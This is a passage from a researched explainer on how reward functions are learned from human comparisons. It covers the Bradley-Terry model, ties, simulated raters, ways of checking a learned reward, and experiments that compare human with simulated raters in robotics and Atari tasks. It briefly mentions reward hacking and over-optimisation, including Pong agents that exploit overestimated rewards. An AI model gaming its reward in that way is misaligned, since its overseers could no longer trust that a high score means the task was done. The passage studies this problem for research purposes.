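# Do reward functions learned from human comparisons track what people intend?

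## How do comparisons become a reward function, and how can the result be checked?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. A reward function assigns numbers to what happens when the agent acts in its environment, and training adjusts the agent to collect a higher total. Arcade games have a built-in reward function because they keep score, but most of what people want from a robot or a chatbot has none. Since the early 2010s, researchers have tried to learn one from human judgement. They show a person two behaviours, or two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and fit a model that predicts the choices. The fitted model then supplies the reward. For language models, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

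The learned reward is useful only as far as it matches the intended objective, which is what the people who set the task want done, whether or not anyone has written it as a formula. It may fail to match if the rater, the person who compares, misreads the screen or presses the wrong key, or if the fitted model generalises badly even from correct answers.

### Why people compare instead of writing a formula

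*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought reward learning from human comparisons to large neural networks. It uses the example of a robot that should scramble an egg to explain why a reward function can be hard to write by hand. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to express a well-scrambled egg in those terms. A designer can write a simpler reward instead, but an agent may then score well on it without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking.

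Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued in *Inverse Reward Design* that a reward function can fail in situations its designer didn't consider. The designer pictures some training scenarios and makes sure the reward produces the right behaviour in them, but the same reward can produce unwanted behaviour on a new type of terrain. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still lists redundant terms, reward hacking and a mismatch with people's preferences as recurring failures of reward design.

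A person who can perform a task can demonstrate it instead of comparing attempts. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in the body of a one-legged simulated robot, but anyone can see which of two clips looks more like a backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* calls the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify" and reports that the agent learned it from about 900 judgements, which took less than an hour to give. Text is also easier to judge than to specify. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. Readers can choose without a correct poem to test against, and often when they couldn't write the better one themselves.

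Raters could instead score each clip out of ten. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. In the robotics tasks, where the scale of rewards varies widely, a model fitted to raw scores also did much worse than one fitted to comparisons. In the Atari games, neither form of feedback was consistently better.

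### The training loop

The 2017 system ran three processes at the same time. In the first, the agent acted and learned from the current estimate of the reward. In the second, the software cut the agent's behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and sent pairs of them to a rater, who marked one clip as better, called a tie, or pressed "can't tell". In the third, the software trained a neural network, called the reward model, to fit all the comparisons so far, which updated the reward estimate the agent was learning from.

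The agent began with random movements, so the early pairs showed mostly flailing. As it improved, the raters' choices came to depend on finer differences in behaviour. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair, and a task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The runs with human feedback used 700 comparisons for a robotics task and 5,500 for an Atari game.

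This method needs little human effort because people see less than 1% of what the agent does. For the rest, the agent receives a prediction of what a person would have preferred, so the reward model must be accurate for behaviour no rater has seen. Christiano and colleagues tried to choose more informative comparisons by fitting three reward models on resampled data and sending raters the pairs on which the three disagreed most. In some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

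People need to keep comparing new pairs throughout training. When the researchers collected all comparisons at the start, some agents in the game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical volleys. DeepMind's own account of the project, *Learning through human feedback*, explains that the agent continues to explore after the feedback ends, so the reward model must estimate rewards for situations that nobody has judged. Some of those estimates are too high, and training then steers the agent towards the situations with overestimated rewards.

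The loop has the same parts for language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, a model trained only to predict the next piece of text. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, the request that a language model answers, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 comparisons. The reward model took a prompt and an answer and produced a single number, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the language model to produce answers with higher numbers. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting point to guard against over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

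The steps were repeated less often here than in the robotics work. Ouyang and colleagues note that they can be repeated indefinitely, with new comparisons collected on the latest model, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been trained on the learned reward.

### From choices to numbers

A comparison contains no number, so the reward model needs an assumption that connects rewards to choices. Nearly all the work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Under it, the chance that a rater prefers one option is a logistic function of the difference in reward. For two clips, let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over all the moments in each clip. Then

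P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Chess ratings work in a similar way. The gap between two players' Elo points gives the odds that one beats the other. The sum of rewards over a clip is its partial return. The idea that people judge clips by this sum is an assumption, and Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead, which is how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones.

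For a language model there is nothing to sum, because the whole answer receives one reward. With a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, the formula becomes

P(y₁ preferred, given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. The standard measure is the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P(1 preferred) + μ₂ log P(2 preferred) ]

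where the sum runs over all comparisons, and μ₁ and μ₂ record the rater's answer: 1 and 0 if the first option won, 0 and 1 if the second did. Each comparison therefore costs the model minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what the rater actually chose.

Suppose the reward model gives one clip a total of 3 and the other a total of 2. The formula then gives a 73% chance that the rater prefers the first clip. If the rater picks the first clip, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picks the second, the loss is 1.31, and training will push the two totals closer together or reverse their order.

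Raters also sometimes make mistakes unrelated to how close the options are, such as hitting the wrong key on an easy pair. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, the chance of an error approaches zero as the difference between the options grows, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. Half of those random answers land on each option, so the chance of choosing a given option becomes 0.9 times the Bradley-Terry figure plus 0.05.

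| Difference in reward | Chance of preferring the higher-reward option | Same, if 10% of answers are random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 95% |

At a difference of 1 the allowance hardly matters. At a difference of 5 it holds the chance to about 94%, and no difference can raise the chance above 95%. The effect on training is larger. A wrong keypress on a pair that is 5 apart produces a loss of 5.0 under the plain formula and 2.9 with the allowance, which keeps the loss from any single answer to at most 3.0. A few slips on obvious pairs can therefore distort the reward much less.

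The formula uses only differences in reward, so comparisons cannot fix the reward's zero point. Knox and colleagues show how shifting that point can reverse a task. In a grid world, a simple map of squares, suppose each step gives the agent a reward of −1 until it reaches a goal. If 2 is added to every step's reward, each step gives +1, and the best plan is to stay away from the goal forever. Both reward functions predict the same choices between clips of equal length. For language models, Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the reward so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

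### Ties and "can't tell"

The 2017 instructions told raters to press "tie" when two clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" when they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. In a pendulum-balancing task, the researchers expected many "tie" answers where both pendulums had fallen and many "can't tell" answers where one had swung off the screen. They counted a tie in the loss as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two rewards together, and dropped every "can't tell" answer. Knox and colleagues offered the same options and also dropped the "can't tell" answers.

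Other studies discourage or rule out ties. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, asked its five volunteers to avoid ties so that every pair produced a decision, and Lambert describes an eight-point scale with no midpoint that was used for early versions of the chatbot Claude. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) calculates how forced choices affect the fitted rewards. It uses a 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model in which a parameter θ controls how likely ties are, and it assumes that raters who see no difference but must choose will choose at random. Under these assumptions, the fitted rewards keep the answers in the right order but understate the differences between them. If the true rewards of two answers differ by 1 and θ is 2, raters would call a tie 27% of the time, and the fitted difference is 0.90. If θ is 5, they would call a tie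 58% of the time, and the fitted difference is 0.58.

Counting a tie as half a vote each way causes the same shrinkage, because on average it contributes exactly as much to the loss as a coin toss would. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that a well-known chatbot ranking had counted ties this way, and recommends models that give ties their own probability. How much this correction improves training on human data is still uncertain, because Liu and colleagues found few human datasets that record ties and had language models label ties instead.

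### Simulated raters

Simulated raters, which are programs that supply comparisons in place of people, are common. In robotics and games, the program usually uses a known reward function to add up the true reward in each clip, then chooses the clip with the higher total. In language research, the simulated rater is usually another model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), for instance, uses a strong reward model in place of the human population because evaluation by people is expensive.

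Human comparisons are affordable for a single experiment. Christiano and colleagues (2017) estimated that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours, or $36 of work at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing. Repeating the experiment multiplies the expense. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, ran each method ten times on each task. Every run produces different clips, so people would have had to answer afresh each time. A simulated rater is a program that answers immediately, at any hour, and applies the same rule in every run. In the 2017 paper, the results with simulated raters are averages of three or five runs, while each human result comes from a single run. One of the human curves is irregular because a contractor departed from the usual schedule.

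As Lee and colleagues stress, a perfect simulated rater is also unrealistic, so their benchmark adds flaws one at a time. One simulated rater flips 10% of its answers, and another chooses between clips with probabilities set by the Bradley-Terry model. A short-sighted rater discounts earlier moments, so a moment ten steps before the end of a clip counts about a third as much as the ending. Others skip pairs in which neither clip contains anything good, or declare a tie when the clips' total rewards are close. The researchers use these raters to find out which learning methods fail when the answers are imperfect, and do not present any of them as a faithful copy of a person.

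Simulated raters are still the default in control tasks. *LEMUR* (2026), which trains agents for several objectives at once, relies mainly on them but adds one human experiment. Its authors were the raters, and each made 200 comparisons in under half an hour. *LEMUR* acknowledges that this shows feasibility but leaves open how people unfamiliar with the task would do.

### Five checks on a learned reward

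Where human comparisons are most needed, nobody has a correct reward function to test the learned one against, so studies rely on five indirect checks. These differ considerably in how much effort they take and what they can establish.

Researchers can check a learned reward in an environment that already has a hand-written one. They hide the hand-written reward from the learner, then use it to grade the trained agent. Christiano and colleagues also blacked out the score display in the Atari games, since the reward model could have read the score there. Grading on the hidden reward gives an exact figure and allows a direct comparison between human and simulated raters. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average scores across seven datasets of 75.5 with human raters and 78.6 with simulated ones.

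A low score could mean either that the raters judged badly or that they wanted something else, and a benchmark can be a poor statement of the objective. The standard robotics scores penalise large torques, which nobody can see in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed that term. Success is also weaker evidence about unaided human judgement if raters can see the answer, as in *Residual Reward Models*, where the interface displayed each clip's cumulative reward above it as a "soft reference".

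Knox and colleagues told people the objective before asking for comparisons. Their subjects learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. The reward was $50 for reaching the destination, minus $50 for hitting a sheep, and small gains or losses for road surfaces, roadblocks and coins. Each subject played practice rounds, compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, and took a comprehension test. After the researchers removed those who scored poorly or preferred hitting the sheep, 1,812 comparisons from 50 people remained.

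Because the intended objective is known exactly, this design can distinguish a faulty theory of how people choose from a faulty objective. It cannot show how people judge when the goal is their own and nobody has explained it to them in dollars. The filtering also removes confused raters whom an ordinary project might keep.

One way to check a reward model is to set aside some human comparisons during fitting and count how often the model picks the same option as the person. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, fitted models on four, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices of unfamiliar raters, compared with 72.4% for raters whose other choices had been used in fitting. Two human raters agreed about 73% of the time, so 100% is not a realistic target.

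The test takes little time or money to repeat, and it shows whether a model has learned more than one group's habits. It cannot detect a mistake that the raters share, because a model that copies the mistake scores better. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) likewise warns that its own metric may mislead if people's stated preferences do not reflect what they believe. Lambert calls accuracy on existing answers "a proxy for a proxy", and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that high accuracy does not guarantee good results after training, because training produces answers unlike those in the test set.

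People can check the result by judging the trained system's answers directly, without using the reward model. Contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and raters who had supplied none of the training data gave similar verdicts. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human judgements to test whether checks on a reward model predict how well the system trained with it performs. They trained nine copies of a language model, each with a different reward model, and collected 12,190 votes from the public on the results. Accuracy on held-out human comparisons was the best predictor of the votes, and their overall benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77. Four of the nine copies finished a few points below the model they had started from, a gap within the margin of error, so the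 training had not measurably improved them.

That study covered only nine reward models and one training method because of the expense. A deeper limit is that the rater is often not the person who wrote the prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that what the user intended may differ from what the rater took the prompt to mean. Raters may also approve an answer on first reading that is incorrect.

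Users know what they meant to ask, so their behaviour after a model's release can help check a learned reward function. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart emoji, which users give to about one message in a thousand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts. The researchers then randomly assigned users to three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The version trained most strongly to earn hearts received 28% more than the baseline.

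Random assignment on that scale gives strong evidence about what users do, but what their behaviour means is less certain. Han and colleagues describe hearts as a practical proxy for satisfaction. Users seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, even when the refusal is right, so the model that predicts hearts sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals.

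## Do people train robots and game players as well as a perfect simulated rater?

A perfect simulated rater always picks the clip with the higher benchmark score, so an agent trained on its answers shows how well the learning method works when every comparison is correct. If an agent trained on human comparisons scores nearly as high, human error has had little effect. In experiments since 2017, agents trained by people have mostly scored somewhat lower than agents trained by the simulated rater, and occasionally higher. The size of the gap depends on the task, the stage of training and the model that learns from the answers.

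### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. For each robotics task, they trained one agent on 700 human comparisons, others on 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from a simulated rater, and others directly on the benchmark score. Learning from 700 comparisons nearly matched direct training on all the robotics tasks. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, agents did slightly better than with direct training. The researchers suggest that the learned reward may have been better shaped, meaning that it rewarded behaviour that usually leads to a high score before the score itself arrived.

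Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the robotics task. At half efficiency, 700 human comparisons train the agent about as well as 350 simulated ones. In most of the Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons gave results similar to or slightly worse than those from 5,500 simulated ones, and the results were often about as good as those from 3,300 simulated ones.

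Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons for the Atari shortfall: raters made mistakes, contractors working on the same run judged differently, and contractors worked at an uneven pace. The uneven pace could matter even if every judgement were correct. The schedule called for frequent comparisons early in training and fewer later. If contractors answer in bursts instead, many of their comparisons cover a narrow range of behaviour. The simulated rater avoids this problem because it always answers on time. The experiment did not measure how much each cause contributed.

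Human raters did worst on Qbert, a game in which the player changes the colour of blocks while avoiding enemies and the edges. The agent trained on their comparisons never got past the first level, although an agent trained on simulated comparisons eventually did nearly as well as one trained directly on the score. The researchers think that short clips of Qbert are confusing. Contractors played each game for five minutes before rating it, but a clip lasted only 1.7 seconds, and raters needed some of that time to work out what was going on. The simulated rater uses the score, so confusing clips don't affect it.

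On two tasks, people did better than the simulated rater. One was Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that should move to the right. Contractors had written instructions to look first for a robot standing upright, and to use speed only to break ties. The benchmark score also includes a bonus for staying upright, but the bonus was less useful to the learning agent than the contractors' strict ranking. Some of the credit therefore belongs to whoever wrote the instructions, and a program that applied the same ranking might have done as well.

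Enduro is a racing game that rewards the player for passing other cars. An agent that steers at random hardly ever passes one, so most early clips score zero, and a simulated rater calls two such clips a tie. Human raters tended to favour any progress towards passing a car. The agent trained on their ratings scored higher than one trained directly on the game's score with the same algorithm. On both tasks, people's ratings departed from the benchmark score and their agents scored higher on it, so a rater that follows the score perfectly does not always train the best agent, even when the goal is a high score.

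The evidence for these results is thin. Each human result comes from a single run, and Christiano and colleagues found that training on a learned reward was less stable than training on the real one, so a poor result could reflect either bad comparisons or an unlucky training run. The failure on Qbert and the success on Ant might both have come out differently a second time. On two of the robotics tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the researchers did the rating because time was short and, unlike ordinary contractors, knew how the algorithm would use the answers.

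### Behaviours that have no score

The backflip described earlier has no benchmark score, so there is no simulated rater to compare people with. The one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat the flip. With 800 comparisons, the researchers taught a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300 comparisons, they taught an Enduro agent to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. It stayed almost exactly level for a substantial part of each game, but changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

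In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) later taught the same one-legged robot a double backflip with 300 comparisons, using a reward model that takes preceding moments into account. A reward model that scores each moment separately failed, because a single moment does not show how many times the robot has already turned.

The 2017 demonstrations provide little evidence of how well ordinary raters would do, because the researchers gave all the feedback themselves and judged success by watching the videos.

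### Fifty raters for every pair

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) addressed both weaknesses of the 2017 study. They recruited 2,033 people from 46 countries through an internal crowdsourcing platform at Apple, where they work. Their agent had to learn to make a simulated two-legged walker stand, walk or run.

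The agent first explored for 10,000 steps without any information about the task. The researchers then collected comparisons in ten rounds, 20,000 steps apart. In each round, 50 people compared each of 200 pairs of clips and chose the first, the second, "equal" or "cannot tell". The most common answer became the label, and the researchers dropped a pair if that answer was "cannot tell". They drew 100 of the remaining pairs at random to train the reward model, so each agent learned from 1,000 comparisons. The last round came at step 190,000, and training continued to step 500,000. People gave about 280,000 judgements in total, an average of 138 each.

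The researchers also trained some agents on simulated comparisons and others directly on the benchmark score. They report results as normalised returns, which divide an agent's benchmark score by the score direct training had reached at the same point. A normalised return of 1 means the agent kept up with direct training. All figures are averages over ten runs.

| Stage | Rater | Stand | Walk | Run |
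|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round only | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Simulated | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The top two rows come from a separate test, in which agents trained for 20,000 steps on a reward learned from the first round alone. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because people and the program judged identical clips. In later rounds they saw different clips, because each agent's behaviour depended on the answers it had already received.

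Agents trained by people did better on all three tasks in that first test. But the ratios compare agents that had barely begun training, so the 1.01 on running means only that one such agent kept pace with another. The advantage was also brief, and the two sets of agents were almost level over the first 190,000 steps as a whole.

Agents trained on human comparisons fell behind those trained on simulated comparisons after the last round. On the standing task, agents trained on simulated comparisons averaged 0.96 for the rest of training, while those trained on human comparisons stayed at 0.61. The standard deviation was 0.03 in each group, so luck cannot explain a gap that large. The gaps on walking and running were smaller.

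No new comparisons corrected the reward model during those last 310,000 steps. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the crowd could no longer guide the agent once its behaviour came close to the target, and that the reward models learned from the crowd generalised less well to good behaviour that nobody had compared.

They attribute the crowd's early advantage to ties. In the first round, the crowd called many ties, but the simulated rater called none because two clips of aimless movement almost never have exactly the same total reward. A forced choice between two such clips teaches the reward model that one is better, when the difference may mean nothing. An earlier result supports this explanation. Lee and colleagues found that on a hard task, making a four-legged robot walk, simulated raters that called ties or skipped poor pairs trained better agents than the perfect rater did.

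### More agreement, worse results

Metcalf and colleagues also measured how far the raters agreed with one another, using a statistic called Fleiss' kappa. A simple agreement rate can mislead, because people who answer at random will sometimes agree. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is how often two raters gave the same answer about the same pair of clips. Chance agreement is how often they would have done so if they had answered at random, using each option as often as the group did. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that everyone always agreed. If raters use all four options equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.1 means that two raters agree about 33% of the time, and a kappa of 0.45 means about 59%.

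Across the three tasks, kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round, conventionally considered poor agreement, to 0.45 in the last, considered moderate. Over the same period, agents trained on human comparisons went from doing better than the others to doing worse.

Metcalf and colleagues give two explanations that are hard to reconcile. They say that comparing clips became harder for people as the agent improved, which would account for the worse results. They also say that it may have become easier, because more pairs contained one clip that was plainly better, which would account for the rising agreement.

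Both trends make sense if the raters increasingly agreed on a standard that differs from the benchmark score. Random mistakes are unlikely to explain the gap, because each label combined the answers of 50 people. If each person independently chose the better of two clips only 60% of the time, the majority would still be right about 90% of the time. The remaining disagreement with the benchmark score would come mostly from errors or opinions that the raters share.

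The results for standing fit this reading. By the eighth round, raters had high agreement on most pairs in the standing task, but not yet in walking or running. Yet over the course of training, the crowd's labels matched the simulated rater's least often on standing, and human comparisons also fell furthest behind on that task. The match on standing did improve slightly towards the end, which is some evidence against this reading.

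Low agreement with the simulated rater did not always mean worse agents. In the first round, the crowd and the simulated rater gave the same label to 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running. Running, where they agreed least, also had the smallest difference in results. Some of the disagreement comes from ties, because the crowd could call a pair equal but the simulated rater always chose one.

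Metcalf and colleagues tested whether it helps to keep only the pairs on which raters agreed most. Using the first round again, they trained agents on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, and 100 random pairs.

| Pairs used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

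Low-agreement pairs gave the worst results on every task, but high-agreement pairs did worse than random ones on two of the three. The pairs on which everyone agrees may be the obvious ones, which teach the reward model little about close calls. The test was also weak, because only about 30 pairs in that round reached moderate agreement, so most pairs in the "highest agreement" group had divided the raters. The crowd also rejected 27 pairs, leaving only 173, so the top and bottom groups overlapped by 27 pairs. Filtering might work differently in a later round.

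### Grading with the simulated rater's own score

Metcalf and colleagues graded their agents with the same score that the simulated rater used to compute its answers. The simulated rater therefore had direct access to the grading formula, while people had a written description and two videos. If the crowd cared about something the formula leaves out, agents trained on its answers would score lower for correctly following its preferences.

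One agent in the paper was trained on human comparisons to walk, but it runs, with both feet off the ground at one point. For walking, the researchers reused the 2017 study's instructions, which told raters to prefer the robot that moved further to the right and, if the two were close, the one whose body was higher. The instructions did not mention keeping a foot on the ground, so a rater who followed them exactly could well prefer a run. The agents trained on these comparisons still averaged 0.80 on the benchmark's walking task in the later part of training. The experiment measured only this benchmark score, which differs from both the intended objective and the instructions given to raters.

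Metcalf and colleagues graded their agents only on the simulated rater's own score. This makes the early result stronger than it looks, because people beat the simulated rater on that score. The late result is weaker, because it shows that agents trained on human comparisons scored lower, but not whether they were worse at standing or walking as people understand the words. To find out, researchers could show the finished agents to new raters, without saying which agent had learned from whom, and ask which ones stand better.

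### What artificial mistakes leave out

The flawed simulated raters in B-Pref, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, are similarly limited because they all start from the benchmark score, and each departs from the perfect rater in only one of the ways described earlier.

Two of these raters give wrong answers at random. The Bradley-Terry rater is wrong mostly when the totals are close, while the rater that reverses a tenth of its answers is wrong as often on easy pairs as on hard ones. The short-sighted rater marks a robot down more for running well and then stumbling than for stumbling early and recovering.

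Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking tasks and two tasks with a robot arm. Both methods did fairly well when the answers were correct, including when the rater called ties or skipped pairs, but both often did poorly with the two raters that give wrong answers at random.

People may not make the kind of mistakes that B-Pref simulates. B-Pref's mistakes are independent, so a vote among many such raters would remove nearly all of them. Metcalf and colleagues took a vote of 50 people on every pair, and their agents still fell behind. B-Pref's raters also all use the benchmark score as their standard of good behaviour, and make mistakes only in applying it.

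Kim and colleagues compared their own answers with a simulated rater's and found disagreements about what counts as good behaviour. In one of their tasks, AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. In one pair of clips, the simulated rater chose the clip in which the robot was nearer the goal, although the robot had flipped over. The human rater chose the clip in which the robot was further away but still on its feet. In another pair, only the human rater took account of the direction in which the robot was heading. In a comparison involving a walking robot, the simulated rater did not account for a fall.

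Kim and colleagues report high rates of disagreement on all their tasks and warn that tests with simulated raters can mislead. Their instructions partly explain the human answers, since they told raters to mark down a robot that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was nearer. In these examples, people were applying a fuller description of the task than the score does, so where their answers differ from the score, the score is wrong.

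### The gap depends on the reward model

Kim and colleagues trained agents offline, from a fixed set of recordings and without practice. This avoids a complication in Metcalf and colleagues' later rounds, where a rater's answers could change which behaviour the rater saw next. Kim and colleagues fitted different kinds of reward model to human and simulated comparisons. The simplest scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. Their own model, Preference Transformer, also uses what came before each moment and learns to give some moments more weight than others.

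In the table, a score of 100 means expert performance in the maze and walking tasks. The robot arm figures are success rates in per cent. Each figure is an average over four datasets.

| Tasks | Direct training on benchmark score | Simplest model, simulated rater | Simplest model, people | Preference Transformer, simulated rater | Preference Transformer, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 59 | 26 | 20 | 50 | 49 |
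| Hopping and walking | 84 | 80 | 62 | 80 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 79 | 77 | 73 | 78 | 75 |

People did worse than the simulated rater in all three groups with the simplest model and with a model that uses earlier moments but weights them all equally. With Preference Transformer, the difference almost disappeared, and people did better than the simulated rater in hopping and walking.

The human answers were the same for every model, so much of what looked like human error under the simplest model came from that model's poor fit to how people choose. The simulated rater chooses by adding up a score for each moment, as the simplest model assumes, so tests with simulated raters favour that model.

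Results vary a lot within these averages. In the hopping and walking group, the whole gap under the simplest model comes from the one-legged hopping robot. On one of its datasets, agents averaged 63 with simulated comparisons and 12 with human ones, and the human figure had a standard deviation of 30 across eight runs. That spread reflects variation in training, because all eight runs used the same set of human answers, and it can't be used to estimate how much the result would change with other raters. The researchers were the raters here too, and they argued that control tasks need expert feedback and that crowdsourced answers can be noisy.

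The AntMaze scores are also affected by a bug in the benchmark, which An, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. In the recordings, the goal moves between attempts, but the test environment always puts it in the same place. When they corrected this, the score of a standard algorithm trained on the benchmark reward fell from 62 to 1.5 on one of the mazes. The flipped robot is still a good example of a disagreement between a person and a program, but the AntMaze averages are weak evidence about which of them trains better agents.

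An and colleagues left out AntMaze and tested a method without a reward model. The method trains a network to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, then adjusts the agent so that its actions resemble those in preferred clips more than those in rejected ones. They used 100 to 500 human comparisons per dataset, some from Kim and colleagues and some of their own. On six walking, running and hopping datasets, their agents averaged 78.8, compared with 82.7 and 85.1 for two standard algorithms that used the benchmark reward. On a task in which a robotic hand manipulates a pen, their agents averaged 75.7, compared with 52.6 for the better of the two standard algorithms.

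The researchers suspect that the pen result arose because the standard algorithms struggle with a hand that has 24 separate controls, while their method avoids the step that causes the trouble. The result does not mean that people's comparisons contained more information than the benchmark reward. When the researchers repeated their tests with simulated comparisons, two methods performed about as well as they had with human ones, but a third did much worse. An and colleagues concluded that human and simulated comparisons are not interchangeable, and that simulated raters are the less realistic test.

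### A 2026 comparison with ten answers per task

The recent paper *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, whose overall averages appeared earlier, presents VOTP, a method that uses only ten comparisons per task. A network already trained on videos of human activity converts each clip into a list of numbers. VOTP then finds which unlabelled clips most resemble the labelled ones and uses the known answers to guess the answers for thousands of other pairs. The reward model learns from both the ten real answers and the guesses.

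The last column below comes from a separate test in the same paper, in which the researchers set every reward to zero, so the agent does little more than imitate the recordings. The figures for opening, sliding and sweeping are success rates in per cent.

| Dataset | Simulated rater | People | All rewards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half expert recordings | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
| Walker, practice recordings | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
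| Walker, half expert recordings | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Open a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Open a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Slide a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

The plate and puck tasks really do share a simulated score of 57.6, as the paper's main results confirm.

Agents average 54.2 points without any useful reward. The simulated rater's answers raise that average by 24.4 points, and human answers raise it by 21.3, about 87% as much.

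The entire human shortfall against the simulated rater comes from the two walker datasets. On the other five, agents trained on human comparisons averaged 75.6, and agents trained on the simulated rater's comparisons averaged 75.2. On the walker dataset with expert recordings, agents trained on human comparisons scored lower than agents with no reward.

Inexperienced raters don't explain this result, since Kim and colleagues, who know robotics well, judged the walker themselves. Four people from outside robotics judged the door, drawer, plate and puck tasks, and agents trained on their answers succeeded 67.2% of the time, against 67.6% with the simulated rater. The rating instructions may partly explain the walker result. Kim and colleagues asked raters to mark down a walker that moved abnormally or seemed about to fall, even if it had travelled further, whereas the benchmark score mainly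 counts forward speed and staying up. With only ten comparisons, a few such disagreements could change the reward a lot. However, the same raters judged the hopper under similar instructions, and those agents did slightly better than the simulated rater's.

The average also leaves out a dataset on which human comparisons worked better than simulated ones. For practice recordings of the hopper, the researchers found that even large numbers of simulated comparisons failed to train good agents with any method they tried. They used human comparisons instead, and VOTP reached 91.1, slightly above what training directly on the benchmark score achieved. Kim and colleagues' simplest model had averaged only 12 on the same dataset with human answers, so on some tasks the learning method matters more than whether a person or a program makes the comparisons.

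The researchers also tried VOTP on a real robot arm, where they could count successes without a benchmark score. With five human comparisons, the arm lifted a banana in eight out of ten attempts. It succeeded in five when the reward model learned from the five comparisons alone, and in two when the arm imitated recorded demonstrations. With ten comparisons, it opened a drawer in seven out of ten attempts, compared with five when the reward model learned from the comparisons alone and four when the arm imitated demonstrations.

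## What do people judge when they compare two clips?

The rater in Kim and colleagues' maze example may have rejected the overturned robot because it will not get any further. Adding up the rewards within a clip leaves out what is likely to happen after the clip ends.

A preference model is an assumption about how people turn a reward function into choices. The software uses this assumption to infer the reward function from people's choices, so a different preference model can produce a different reward function.

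### Two ways to score a clip

Under the standard preference model, the chance that a rater prefers clip 1 is 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))), where R₁ and R₂ are the clips' partial returns. Knox and colleagues propose regret instead. Let V(start) be the highest total reward that an agent could still collect from the clip's first position, and V(end) the highest total it could still collect from the last position. If nothing in the task depends on chance,

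regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

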